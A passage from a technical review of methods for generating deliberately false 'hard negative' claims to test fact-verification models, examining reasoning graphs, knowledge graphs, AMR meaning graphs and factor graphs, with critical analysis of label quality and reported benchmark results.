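A second prompt has the model pick exactly one context or interpretation node and make it false with a minimal change. The model explains in a sentence or two how this error leads to a false claim, and then writes that claim. The model doesn't change the observations, so the new claim mentions the same entities and values as the true one. The prompt also forbids changing numbers, swapping labels, making causal claims and using outside knowledge.

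The errors differ by type of evidence. In clinical trials, the model might drop a qualifier, widen the population or attribute a result to the wrong treatment group. In tables, it might compare results that have different baselines, or count missing values as zeros in a sum. In charts, it might ignore the boundary between two panels, or extend what is true at one point to the whole plot.

Before finishing, the model checks its claim against five conditions and revises it if it fails any. The claim must be plausible given the same evidence. No single observation or sentence may refute it, but a reader must be able to refute it by combining several pieces of evidence. It must contain no new entities, values or outside knowledge, and it must not seem obviously false or ambiguous to a careful reader.

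The graph helps a reviewer by showing where the error is. But it guarantees only that the new claim departs from the reasoning the model wrote down. If the original node was narrower than the evidence allows, a broader version of it may still be true. The self-check offers limited protection because the model is again judging its own work.

### A trial open only to Japanese women

One of the paper's worked examples starts from the entry requirements of a trial for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with unusually high levels of a growth-promoting protein. The true claim is that patients must have confirmed HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour larger than 2 cm. The graph, slightly condensed, looks like this:

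| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation 1 | Patients need primary invasive breast cancer |
| Observation 2 | The primary tumour must exceed 2 cm |
| Observation 3 | The tumour must be HER2-positive |
| Observation 4 | Patients must have had no earlier therapy for breast cancer |
| Observation 5 | Only Japanese women are eligible |
| Context 1 | The trial requires both invasive cancer and HER2-positive status |
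| Context 2 | The size and therapy rules define an untreated population |
| Context 3 | Only Japanese women with primary invasive breast cancer may enrol |
| Interpretation 1 | The trial targets HER2-positive tumours with a HER2-directed therapy |
| Interpretation 2 | The listed requirements describe who may enrol |

The published graph has two interpretation nodes, but the paper's description of the method has three. Interpretation 1 mentions a HER2-directed therapy that appears in none of the observations. The model had the full trial report and may have found the therapy there.

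GPT-5-mini corrupted Context 3 so that women with this cancer are eligible regardless of nationality, but Observation 5 still has the restriction. In the resulting claim, women with a primary tumour larger than 2 cm are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The disease and tumour size are correct, so a verifier that checks only those will accept the claim.

The claim is clearly false, but a single line of the source, "only Japanese women are eligible", refutes it, and under the prompt's instructions no single sentence should be able to. The paper's formal definition is more lenient, since it allows one piece of evidence to contradict the less salient constraint. But that line addresses the nationality constraint as directly as any line addresses tumour size, so the two constraints are equally salient by that definition, and this hard negative is very close to an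 ordinary one.

Another change in the wording added a second error. The true claim lists what patients *must* have, while the false one says which women *are* eligible, so a woman who has already had therapy would be a second counterexample. The gold label is still correct, but a verifier can reject the claim without noticing the planted error.

### What validation removed

An author with a background in computer science reviewed every generated claim. The reviewer saw the evidence, the graph, the corrupted node and the final claim, and judged whether the claim was clearly false and whether the corruption was valid. Whether a reviewer should know where the error is supposed to be is a separate validation problem.

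The reviewer kept 203 of 242 claims about trials (83.9%), 200 of 230 about tables (87.0%) and 180 of 213 about charts (84.5%). Overall, 583 of 685 claims (85.1%) passed, so roughly one in seven failed despite the self-check.

Most of the 102 rejected claims were ambiguous. According to Liu and colleagues, these claims added a higher-level interpretation, an outside assumption or a broad statistical conclusion that the source neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. Fewer were accidentally true, typically because an overgeneralisation was compatible with the evidence. The paper does not give separate counts for ambiguous and true claims.

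Many of the claims the paper calls ambiguous seem to be simply unsupported. They would be good negatives under the closed-world standard that the paper applies to models. The reviewer applied a stricter standard, keeping only claims that the evidence appeared to contradict. This was sensible because the labels then do not depend on how a verifier treats missing evidence.

Liu and colleagues defend using one reviewer by saying that the judgment was simple and that they were diagnosing a weakness, not building a reusable benchmark. They add that, for clinical trials, the reviewer only had to compare a claim with a text, not assess its medical validity. They acknowledge that several annotators would have given stronger labels. With only one reviewer, there is no measure of how often a second would have disagreed, and one of the published examples gives some reason for doubt.

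### A planted error that may be true

The SciTab example comes from a table in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (Martins, Niculae and colleagues, 2020), which compares ways for a model to distribute its attention when it answers questions about an image. The usual method, softmax, gives every region of the image some weight. Sparsemax can give many regions no weight, and TVmax also encourages neighbouring regions to have the same weight.

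The true claim is that the model with TVmax in its final attention layer has the highest accuracy. The graph has an interpretation node with the same meaning, which GPT-5-mini corrupted into the claim that configurations with TVmax "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings". Liu and colleagues describe the corrupted claim as an unsupported generalisation from one configuration to all of them.

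The table has three settings, because a model can attend to a grid of image cells, to boxes drawn around objects, or to both. Overall accuracy on the main test was as follows:

| Setting | Best model without TVmax | Best model with TVmax |
|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 65.97 | 66.17 |
| Boxes | 69.19 | None in the table |
| Both | 69.17 | 69.28 |

TVmax leads in both settings where it appears, and on all three types of question in both test splits in the table. The boxes-only setting has no TVmax model, and probably could not have one, because Martins and colleagues define TVmax for scores arranged in rows and columns, like the cells of an image grid, and a collection of boxes has no such arrangement.

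The corrupted statement is true if "all attention settings" means only the settings that use TVmax. It is false if the phrase means all three settings, because sparsemax has the best score with boxes alone. It is also false if it means that every TVmax model beats every other model in the table, because the image-only TVmax models score about three points below the models that use boxes. A careful reader could choose any of these interpretations. Martins and colleagues wrote that the models with TVmax in the output layer outperform those with softmax and sparsemax, which is close to the corrupted statement.

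The paper doesn't print the final claim for this example, and the claim GPT-5-mini wrote may have been more precise than the node. But the reviewer also had to approve the corruption, which is arguably ambiguous because of an empty cell. Someone reading only the graph would see that a conclusion about one configuration had been extended to all of them, but would need to check the table to see that the broader conclusion nearly holds.

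The chart example has a similar weakness. The chart plots the accuracy of several object detection models at nine levels of noise, and the true claim is that one model beats the baseline by about 0.15 at level 3. The false claim extends this advantage to most noise levels. All the measurements in the reasoning graph come from level 3, so they don't support the broader claim, but they don't contradict it either. Only the rest of the chart can show whether it is false. A model far ahead at one noise level may well be ahead at most, just as a drug that helped some patients may have helped most.

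### How far the scores fell

Liu and colleagues tested eight proprietary models on the ordinary negatives and on their hard negatives. The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points, from the ordinary to the hard negatives. The standard errors were calculated for this report from the published scores, assuming the two sets are independent samples of about 200 claims each.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
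|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 ± 2.8 | 2.0 ± 2.7 | 4.8 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 9.5 ± 3.3 | 11.2 ± 3.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.2 ± 3.6 | 11.0 ± 3.8 | 24.4 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 ± 4.0 | 14.0 ± 4.3 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 ± 3.9 | 15.0 ± 3.8 | 26.7 ± 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 ± 3.3 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 14.5 ± 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.9 | 11.7 ± 3.0 |
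| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.1 ± 3.1 |

Every model did worse on the hard negatives in every domain. On clinical trials, the drops range from 5.4 to 14.2 points in the paper's table, but from 3.0 to 12.7 in its text. The drops average 13.4 points on charts, 8.9 on trials and 8.2 on tables, although the text describes them as larger on both charts and tables than on trials.

Liu and colleagues write that the gaps exceed a sampling uncertainty of 3 points, which is roughly one standard error for a single score. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error, and a drop has to be about twice that error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Eight of the 24 drops are smaller than that: all three for GPT-5.4, those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on trials and tables, those for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tables and charts, and the one for GPT-4o-mini on charts. The two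 drops of 6.4 points on trials barely reach that size.

The small drops are probably not all noise, since they are in the same direction. Averaged over the three domains, GPT-5.4's drop is 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.6. But a few wrong gold labels among the hard negatives could explain much of a gap that size.

Some of the chart scores also do not fit the number of validated claims. The reviewer kept 180 of the 213 chart claims, but no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives o4-mini's score of 63.4%, while 135 out of 213 does. The same is true of the chart scores for GPT-4o-mini and both Claude models. On trials and tables, all the scores fit the validated counts of 203 and 200.

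The simplest explanation is that the chart results include the 33 claims the reviewer rejected as ambiguous or accidentally true. This is uncertain, because averaging over repeated runs could also produce such figures, and the chart scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini fit neither count. If the rejected claims are included, the largest drops in the paper are probably somewhat too large, since a model would have lost a point for correctly accepting an accidentally true claim.

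GPT-5-mini wrote all the hard negatives and checked each one. As a verifier, it then accepted 15% of those about trials, 18% about tables and 27% about charts.

### Does a drop reveal the shortcut?

According to the paper's Proposition 3, a drop on the hard negatives is diagnostic of salient-constraint checking, and the absence of a drop supports full checking. Proposition 3 does not follow from the other two. A verifier that used only the shortcut would reject nearly all the ordinary negatives and none of the hard ones, but the lowest score on hard negatives was 50.7%, and most were above 70%.

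The drop in score from ordinary to hard negatives gives a rough upper limit on how often the models used the shortcut. Suppose a model uses it on a share q of the claims, and otherwise does as well on hard negatives as on ordinary ones. Its score on hard negatives is then (1 − q) times its score on ordinary ones. The largest drop, Gemini 3.0 Flash's fall from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts, gives q = 31%. For GPT-5.4, q is between 2% and 6%. Even if the shortcut caused the entire drop, these models would not be using it on most claims.

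A verifier that tries to check everything would also do worse on the hard negatives if combining evidence is harder than looking something up. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the shortcut, and the two may overlap, since a model might stop checking when it gets difficult.

Some independent evidence suggests that prominent words mislead models. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark in which models must find the error in a scientific text, reports that 61% of the mistakes in locating errors consisted of picking a prominent but unrelated term. In a passage on DNA replication, for instance, models often highlighted "RNA" when the error was elsewhere. The share fell only from 67% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 61% for one with 70 billion. However, these were older open models, and choosing the wrong word as the error differs from accepting a claim because its main part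 is true.

Using a larger model did not remove the gap in Liu and colleagues' experiments either. They tested the open Qwen3 models in several sizes, and the one with 32 billion parameters rejected 93.6% of the ordinary negatives about trials but only 73.4% of the hard ones.

With randomness turned off, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rejected 86.5% of the ordinary negatives about tables and 27% of the hard ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the low figure to a strong tendency to accept claims, but a model with that tendency would not reject so many ordinary negatives. Such a small model seems unlikely to have read the tables well enough to reject those claims by checking them. It may have reacted to wording typical of claims that InstructGPT had reversed, in which case that wording explains part of the gap. Running the verifiers on the claims without the tables would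 test this.

### Giving the verifier parts of the graph

To find out where the eight models fail, Liu and colleagues gave them four versions of the evidence. The first had only the original document. The others added the true observations, then the true context nodes, and then the true interpretation nodes.

With the observations alone, accuracy on hard negatives stayed level for trials, rose slightly for tables and fell for charts. Adding the context nodes raised accuracy moderately in all three domains. With the whole graph, models scored close to the maximum on trials and tables but only returned to their original accuracy on charts, perhaps because the written descriptions interfered with reading the image.

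Liu and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant facts but cannot combine them. The result for the observations is fairly good evidence for the first claim. If models failed mainly because they overlooked facts in a long document, a short list of those facts should have helped.

The gains from the other two layers are harder to interpret. The planted error is a corrupted version of one context or interpretation node, so a verifier given the true version sees a sentence that directly contradicts the claim. In the breast cancer example, Context 3 states that only Japanese women may enrol. The task then becomes comparing two sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for the full graph, but it also applies to the context layer whenever the error is in that layer. The results also cover only hard negatives, so a verifier that became more likely to reject every claim would show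 the same gains. Scores on true claims with the same graphs would have shown whether this had happened.

### Stricter instructions

A model might be able to combine evidence but only do so when told to. Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had the largest drops on tables and charts. They compared the plain instruction with four others. In two, they told the model to follow either the open-world or the closed-world assumption. In the other two, they told it to split the claim into minimal parts, then apply one of those assumptions to each part.

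They plotted each version by the share of true claims the model accepted and the share of hard negatives it wrongly accepted. Stricter instructions led the model to reject more hard negatives but also more true claims, whereas a better verifier would accept more true claims and fewer hard negatives. From most to least permissive, the versions were open-world with splitting, plain open-world, the original instruction, closed-world, and closed-world with splitting. Even with the strictest version, the model scored lower on hard negatives than on ordinary ones.

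Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the plain instruction lay on about the same curve as the five versions of Gemini. This suggests that Claude's drops are smaller because it rejects claims more readily, and that it is no better at telling true claims from hard negatives. The main results also support this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, while Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 75.6%, yet the two models' average accuracy across true claims and hard negatives differed by less than two points in every domain.

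A small drop on hard negatives is therefore weak evidence of careful checking, since a verifier that rejects every claim has no drop at all. GPT-5.4 had a small drop on charts, but it accepted only 55.9% of the true claims there. On trials and tables it did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both measures, so a tendency to reject claims does not explain all the differences between models.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data made with their method, using both imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to reject claims in general, but it did not get better at reasoning about how the evidence fits together.

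They also tested whether models check their own answers in the same way. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, answered about 200 questions each from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and then judged its own answers. The share of rejections that identified a real error was 25% without closed-world instructions and 27% with them on GPQA, and 26% and 29% on AIME. These differences are well within sampling noise, because each case had about 75 to 130 rejections.

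### Scoring the reasoning

For the clinical trials, Liu and colleagues also had an LLM judge score the reasoning that three models wrote before giving their verdicts. The judge used four criteria, such as whether the model listed the claim's constraints and whether it went beyond the salient one. The total score ranged from 0 for salient-constraint checking to 100 for full checking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the hard negatives (89.2), followed by GPT-5-mini (88.0) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (84.9), in line with their accuracy. But all three scores are near the full-checking end of the scale. Even when models wrongly accepted a hard negative, their reasoning averaged between 64 and 71, above the midpoint. All three also scored higher on hard negatives than on ordinary ones, so they apparently checked more thoroughly when the claims were ones they got wrong more often. This pattern fits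 failed attempts at full checking at least as well as a shortcut.

The judge's scores also depend partly on the verdict, because the rubric deducts points for noticing a gap and accepting the claim anyway. One annotator scored 50 of the same texts, and those scores correlated moderately with the judge's (about 0.47).

### Length and style

The hard negatives tend to be longer than the ordinary ones, so length alone might have made them harder. To test this, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary negatives from each domain in a longer, more formal style, keeping the same error. Accuracy barely changed, so length and formality probably do not explain the drops. The test does not cover other differences in wording, such as possible traces of InstructGPT's edits.

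Another worry was that GPT-5-mini might do unusually well or badly on claims in its own style. As a check, Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrased 50 hard negatives from each domain, and both models judged the original and rephrased versions. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model correctly rejected.

| Domain | GPT-5-mini: original / rephrased | Gemini 3.0 Flash: original / rephrased |
|---|---|---|
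| Clinical trials | 86 / 86 | 76 / 76 |
| Tables | 82 / 74 | 70 / 72 |
| Charts | 66 / 78 | 70 / 66 |

GPT-5-mini did better on its own wording for tables and worse for charts, so the results show no consistent preference. But with 50 claims per cell, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of up to about 9 points if the samples are treated as independent. The actual standard error may be smaller because both versions contain the same claims, but the test could still have missed a style effect of several points, and several of the drops in the main results are no larger than that.

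Rephrasing also changes only the style. GPT-5-mini still chose which node to corrupt and how, so the hard negatives contain the kinds of error that one model produced. A different generator might have planted errors that are easier or harder for these verifiers to detect.

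## Generating false claims from knowledge graphs, meaning graphs and factor graphs

GPT-5-mini wrote each three-layer reasoning graph, so nothing outside the model guaranteed that the graph was right. Other researchers start from graphs with fixed rules, such as databases of facts or diagrams of what a sentence means, which makes every edit explicit. A program can replace one node, record which one, and later count how many claims had a name, date or negation changed. But the record only shows that a claim changed, and the changed claim can still be true.

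### Missing links in knowledge graphs

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Chopin, occupation, composer). The simplest way to make a false claim is to replace the tail and check that the new triple is not in the graph. This works if the relation allows only one value. A person has one city of birth, so if the graph correctly gives Oslo, Paris is wrong. But a person can have several occupations, and the graph may not list them all. A missing triple is therefore unsupported but not necessarily false, unless we make the *closed-world assumption* that every true triple is in the graph.

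Safavi and Koutra (2020) dealt with this in *CoDEx* by labelling the negatives by hand. They used Wikidata and had five embedding models, which represent entities and relations as vectors and score how well a triple fits together, propose new tails. A proposal became a candidate if it had the same type as the true tail, was among a model's top ten predictions and formed a triple missing from the graph. They then labelled every candidate in two of their three datasets as true or false, and drew 24,276 hard negatives from the false ones, such as the claims that Chopin was a conductor and that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO.

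They compared these with two kinds of random negative, one with tails drawn uniformly and one with tails drawn more often if they are common in the graph. The table shows the five models' accuracy on the larger hand-labelled dataset, where half the triples are true.

| Model | Uniform random | Frequency-weighted random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 97.7 | 92.1 | 81.8 |
| TransE | 98.6 | 93.2 | 79.7 |
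| ComplEx | 98.4 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| ConvE | 97.9 | 93.4 | 82.6 |
| TuckER | 97.7 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

TransE was the best of the five models on uniform random negatives and the worst on hard ones. But the hard negatives came from these same five models, so they might be easier for a different kind of verifier.

Two other annotators judged 100 random candidates to check the labels, and on average they agreed with Safavi and Koutra 89.5% of the time. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labelled a triple true and the annotator had labelled it false. The reverse, where a supposed negative may be true, therefore made up about 2% of all judgments. The rate is probably higher among the published negatives, because the sample also included candidates that Safavi and Koutra had labelled true and left out.

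Problems in the instructions would not show up in the agreement figure, because all annotators had the same instructions. Safavi and Koutra told annotators to choose "false" if they found no reliable, specific information supporting a triple, which is a closed-world rule. They also asked for specific occupations, so annotators had to label "guitarist" false for a person mainly known for singing, even if that person played the guitar. Some gold labels may therefore be correct under the guidelines but wrong if the claim is taken literally.

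In *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) used plain random swaps to make false triples for testing SHARP, an agent that looks for evidence in Wikidata, in Wikipedia and on the web. They drew three sets of 1,000 true triples from each of two benchmarks, and turned half of each set into negatives by replacing the head or tail with another entity of the same type. They then checked the negatives by hand and removed those that evidence could still support. Their description of the procedure doesn't include the number removed, so it doesn't show how often such a swap produces a true triple.

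SHARP, using the language model Qwen3-Max, averaged 87.1% accuracy on FB15K-237, drawn from the older graph Freebase, and 93.6% on Wikidata5M-Ind. The false triples don't seem to have been very hard to reject. On Wikidata5M-Ind, Qwen3-Max without tools accepted only 53.4% of the true triples, but its published precision implies that it rejected about 96% of the false ones. SHARP accepted 89.1% of the true triples and rejected about 98% of the false ones, so nearly all the improvement was on true triples.

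Ma and colleagues warn that old benchmark labels can conflict with current evidence even after the manual check. Of the 191 errors SHARP made on one test set from each benchmark, they attributed 16 to a conflict between the graph's label and outside text. In those cases, it is at least unclear whether SHARP or the label was wrong.

### Swapping and negating parts of a sentence

Turning triples into sentences creates more ways for a negative to fail. *FactKG*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), has 108,674 claims with labels based on DBpedia, another large knowledge graph. To make false claims, the researchers usually replaced an entity with another of the same type that was more than four links away from every entity in the claim. A language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, also had to predict that the old and new sentences each contradicted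 the other.

The distance rule helps avoid swaps that leave a claim true. Kim and colleagues give the example of replacing "Washington, D.C." with "America" in a sentence about where the White House is. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 altered claims, and both judged 99.4% of them refuted.

Choosing distant entities may make the claims less plausible. Kim and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the claims without any evidence, and it labeled 65.2% correctly. Always choosing the more common label would get 51.4%. BERT may have relied on facts learned from Wikipedia, which was part of its original training data. But BlueBERT, a version trained on biomedical text instead, got 59.9%, so the claims probably contain some cues to the correct label.

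Kim and colleagues also swapped relations, for example "current team" for "former team". They treated "child" as interchangeable with "successor", and "director" with "writer". Monarchs' children often succeed them, and many directors write their own films, so such a swap can easily produce a true claim. The distance rule cannot prevent this, because the entities stay the same. The high score in the human check suggests this rarely happened.

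Negation is harder to control. Kim and colleagues illustrate their labelling rule with the cruise ship AIDAstella, which was built by Meyer Werft, a shipyard in Papenburg. Replacing Papenburg with New York makes the claim false. If a model then adds "not", the label depends on where the word goes, because the claim combines a true part (Meyer Werft built the ship) with a false one (Meyer Werft is in New York).

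| Claim | Meaning behind the label | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft, not in New York | A and not-B | Supported |
| AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in New York | Not-A and B | Refuted |
| AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft, not in New York | Not-A and not-B | Refuted |

The second label is doubtful. Many readers would take "not" to cover the whole phrase, so that the claim means "not (A and B)". On this reading, the claim is accidentally true, since nobody built the ship in New York.

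Another FactKG example has the opposite problem. FactKG labels "AIDAstella was not built by Samsung, not in Papenburg" as supported, because Samsung did not build the ship and is not the shipyard in Papenburg. But the sentence also seems to say that the ship was not built in Papenburg, which is false. FactKG has 15,613 claims with negations, though only some are compound claims like these. The review of 1,000 claims tested the substitutions, not the negation rule.

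In biomedicine, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, developed a method called KBIN, which swaps related medical concepts. It works as follows:

1. Find the concepts in a supported claim and link them to UMLS, a large medical thesaurus.
2. For each concept, collect its siblings of the same type in the thesaurus and keep the 20 closest in meaning.
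3. Put each sibling into the claim under its various names and keep the wording that a language model finds most natural.
4. Choose the version that an inference model scores as contradicting the original most strongly.

Annotators judged 100 KBIN claims and 100 from each of two simpler methods. For each claim, they saw the original and decided whether the new one had to be false if the original was true. The table leaves out claims they could not understand.

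| Method | Definitely false | Might be true | Definitely true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a concept with a random one of the same type | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Remove keywords and let a language model fill the gaps | 10 | 64 | 9 |
| KBIN | 15 | 75 | 3 |

KBIN did best, but only 15 of its 93 readable claims (16%) were definitely false. A finding about one drug rarely rules out the same finding about a related drug. Wright and colleagues quote a review that names riluzole and edaravone as the only approved drugs in widespread use for the nerve disease ALS. Replacing riluzole with edaravone in "Riluzole is an approved treatment for ALS" produces another true claim. Changing a verb works better. In one of their examples, KBIN replaced "prevents" with "accelerates", which contradicts the original, but most of its edits changed nouns.

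The contrast with FactKG's 99.4% probably comes more from the claims and the standard of judgment than from the quality of the swaps. Many FactKG claims concern questions with one answer, such as who built a ship. The KBIN annotators also judged by the original claim alone, and the full abstract might have contradicted some of the 75 claims that "might be true".

Wright and colleagues nevertheless labelled their KBIN claims "refuted" and used them as training data. The resulting verifiers had F1 scores of about 71 on human-written claims, compared with 77.7 for a verifier trained on such claims. Doubtful labels can therefore be useful for training, but in a test set a careful verifier may lose a point for each one.

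### Editing the meaning of a sentence

Knowledge graphs contain only recorded facts, but one can draw a meaning graph for almost any sentence. *Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR) is a notation in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled links show how they relate. For "The dog bit the postman", the graph has a "bite" node linked to the dog as the agent and to the postman as the one bitten. "The postman was bitten by the dog" has the same graph, because AMR does not represent differences in grammar. Swapping the two roles gives "The postman bit the dog", and adding a polarity link gives "The dog did not bite the postman".

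*AMRFACT* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used such edits to train a detector of errors in news summaries. One model converts a correct summary sentence into a graph, a program edits the graph, and a second model turns it back into text. The paper illustrates its five types of edit with an article about the tennis player Martina Hingis. Most of the examples edit a summary sentence saying that Hingis ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007.

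| Type of edit | Share of final negatives | Change in the example | What the quoted article text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 35.9% | "Ended" becomes "began" | Supports the new claim |
| Entity | 33.8% | Hingis becomes Kournikova | Neither |
| Circumstance | 10.6% | 2007 becomes 2014 | Contradicts it |
| Link between events | 3.7% | "After" becomes "before" | Contradicts it |
| Information from outside the article | 16.2% | Wimbledon becomes the All England Club | Neither, though the claim is true |

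Two of the five examples are true. According to the article, Hingis received a two-year suspension for the positive test, so she did *begin* a ban after testing positive. The last example is based on a different sentence, in which Hingis and Kournikova are to play together at Wimbledon. Wimbledon takes place at the All England Club, so only the wording has changed.

Qiu and colleagues knew that some edits leave a sentence true, and built a filter called NegFilter to remove them. Let D be the article, S⁺ the original sentence and S⁻ the edited one. NegFilter keeps S⁻ only if

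N(S⁺, S⁻) < 0.9 and B(D, S⁻) > −1.8.

N is an inference model's score for whether the original sentence entails the edited one. A high score suggests that the edit changed too little. B is BARTScore, roughly the average log-probability per word that a summarising model gives the edited sentence after reading the article. The threshold of −1.8 means an average probability of about 17% per word, and sentences that score below it probably differ too much from the article.

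Neither condition requires the article to contradict the new sentence. The first compares the new sentence only with the old one, and the second is likely to favour true statements about the article as much as plausible false ones. The claim that Hingis began a ban would probably pass both, because an inference model is likely to treat "began" and "ended" as opposites and the claim fits the article closely.

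The filter is strict in another sense, since the edits produced 141,570 negatives and the final balanced dataset includes only 7,917 of them, about 6%. Qiu and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering by training detectors with and without it and testing them on human-labeled summaries. They also applied the filter to two older datasets, FactCC, which uses rules to alter sentences, and Falsesum, which has a model fill in missing parts. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct and incorrect summaries.

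| Training data | Without NegFilter | With NegFilter |
|---|---|---|
| AMRFact | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| FactCC | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Falsesum | 52.6 | 56.0 |

Filtering helped in all three cases, even though it discarded more than 90% of the data. But this doesn't show how many of the remaining negatives are false, because the gain could come from removing true sentences, irrelevant ones or both. Qiu and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best detector on a validation set.

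Because the edit types were recorded, Qiu and colleagues could also remove one type at a time and retrain the detector. Removing the edits that introduced wrong links between events lowered the score the most, from 68.2 to 63.4, although these edits were the rarest type.

Qiu and colleagues also looked at 50 incorrect summaries that their detector had accepted. In 14, the supposed error was information from outside the article, and in 8 of those the information was true. One summary correctly called Martyn Williams a former captain of Wales, which was not in the article.

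*AdvERSEM*, by Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025), uses meaning graphs to test verifiers. GPT-4o does every step. It converts a claim into an AMR graph, edits the graph and turns it back into text. Some edits are meant to preserve the label, such as adding a source or a minor detail, and others are meant to reverse it, such as adding a negation or an expression of doubt. GPT-4o then filters the results, keeping a label-preserving edit only if the old and new claims entail each other, and a label-reversing edit only if they contradict each other.

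This is a stronger requirement than NegFilter's, but human labels agreed with the automatic ones for only 13 of 33 claims with reversed labels (39%), compared with 23 of 24 claims with preserved labels (96%). The sample is small, but even with a generous allowance for chance, a large share of the reversed labels are doubtful.

One of their examples suggests why. An edit meant to reverse the label produced the claim that "the general public doubts" a statement about a screenwriter's birth date and profession. Evidence about the screenwriter's life would not normally show what the public doubts, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Even edits meant to preserve the label can add unsupported details. One added "according to industry insiders" to a claim about a film, though the evidence may never mention insiders.

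Because agreement was low, Dhole and colleagues made a separate test set of 200 claims by running 20 existing claims through the edits and correcting the results by hand.

### Sampling features from a factor graph

A *factor graph* represents a probability distribution over many variables as a product of smaller functions, called factors, each involving only a few of the variables:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

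If the variables are features of a statement, such as its subject and the kind of result it gives, a program can sample varied combinations that still fit together. The aim is to avoid the repetition that language models tend to produce when given only a general instruction.

*Euston*, a technical report from FLock.io and the University of Oxford (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), describes using a generator called GraphSynth to train a model to recognise false mathematics. GraphSynth first samples a combination of features. As the language model writes, GraphSynth blocks words that would break the required form, and a verifier checks each stretch of text for logical contradictions and rejects any it finds. Each true statement from a research paper is paired with a corrupted version that has the same features, which produced 3,026 pairs from papers dated 2010 to 2025.

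These controls keep a statement well formed and consistent, but they don't ensure that it is false. Cheng and colleagues mention corruptions such as weakening a hypothesis or changing a constant by a factor of two. If the new constant only loosens a bound, the theorem stays true, as happened in BrokenMath. Theorems also often hold under weaker hypotheses than the published ones.

Cheng and colleagues checked that the training statements did not overlap with the test statements, but they do not mention having a person or proof-checking software confirm that the corrupted statements are false. The origin of the pairs is also unclear. They attribute the pairs to GraphSynth in the main text, but in a note on reproducibility they describe the training data as a dataset from the makers of BrokenArXiv, the monthly benchmark of false mathematical claims.

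To test whether the graph helped, the researchers made a training set of the same size by prompting a model to rewrite statements over several rounds, without GraphSynth's constraints. Training on this set raised balanced accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 34 points for GraphSynth. The researchers had lost the evaluation files for the prompted version, so they reconstructed its result from logs and marked it as approximate.

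Even at face value, this comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the negatives. The untrained model scored 29.5%, well below the 50% it would get by always answering "false", because it ran out of space before giving a verdict on 38% of the statements, and those counted as wrong. A gain of 10 points still leaves the prompted version at about 40%, and it may have scored that low only because it didn't learn to finish its answers.

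### Tests that contain only false statements

The results for Euston, the trained model, show why a test needs true statements too. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements in matched pairs. The last column of the table shows results for a hypothetical verifier that rejects every statement. I calculated the first and last rows from the published figures.

| | Before training | Euston | Rejects everything |
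|---|---|---|---|
| False statements rejected | 38.0% | 79.0% | 100% |
| True statements rejected | 38.5% | 51.5% | 100% |
| Difference between the two | −0.5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 29.5% | 63.75% | 50% |
| Consistency (both statements in a pair right) | 8.5% | 34.5% | 0% |

Euston's rejection rate rose by 41 points on false statements and by 13 points on true ones, so its ability to tell them apart improved by 28 points. A test with only false statements would have overstated this improvement, and could not have shown that Euston rejects more than half of all true statements.

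The same thing happened on BrokenArXiv's April 2026 edition, whose 61 problems are all based on false statements. Asking for disproofs raised the score by 46.5 points, from 40.4% to 86.9%. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model can achieve this gain by answering "false" more often. On the benchmark's other measure, which tests whether a model goes along with a false statement, the gain was only 4.9 points and could be due to chance.

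If 1% of the statements in a collection were false, Euston would correctly flag 0.79% of the collection, but its high rejection rate would lead it to wrongly flag about 51%. Only about 1.5% of its warnings would be right.

Accidentally true claims make a false-only test even more misleading. If 5% of the claims labeled false are true, a perfect verifier accepts them and scores 95%, while one that rejects everything scores 100%. Doubling the size of the test by adding true claims raises the perfect verifier's score to 97.5% and lowers the other's to 50%.

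## Why selecting the hardest claims collects wrong labels

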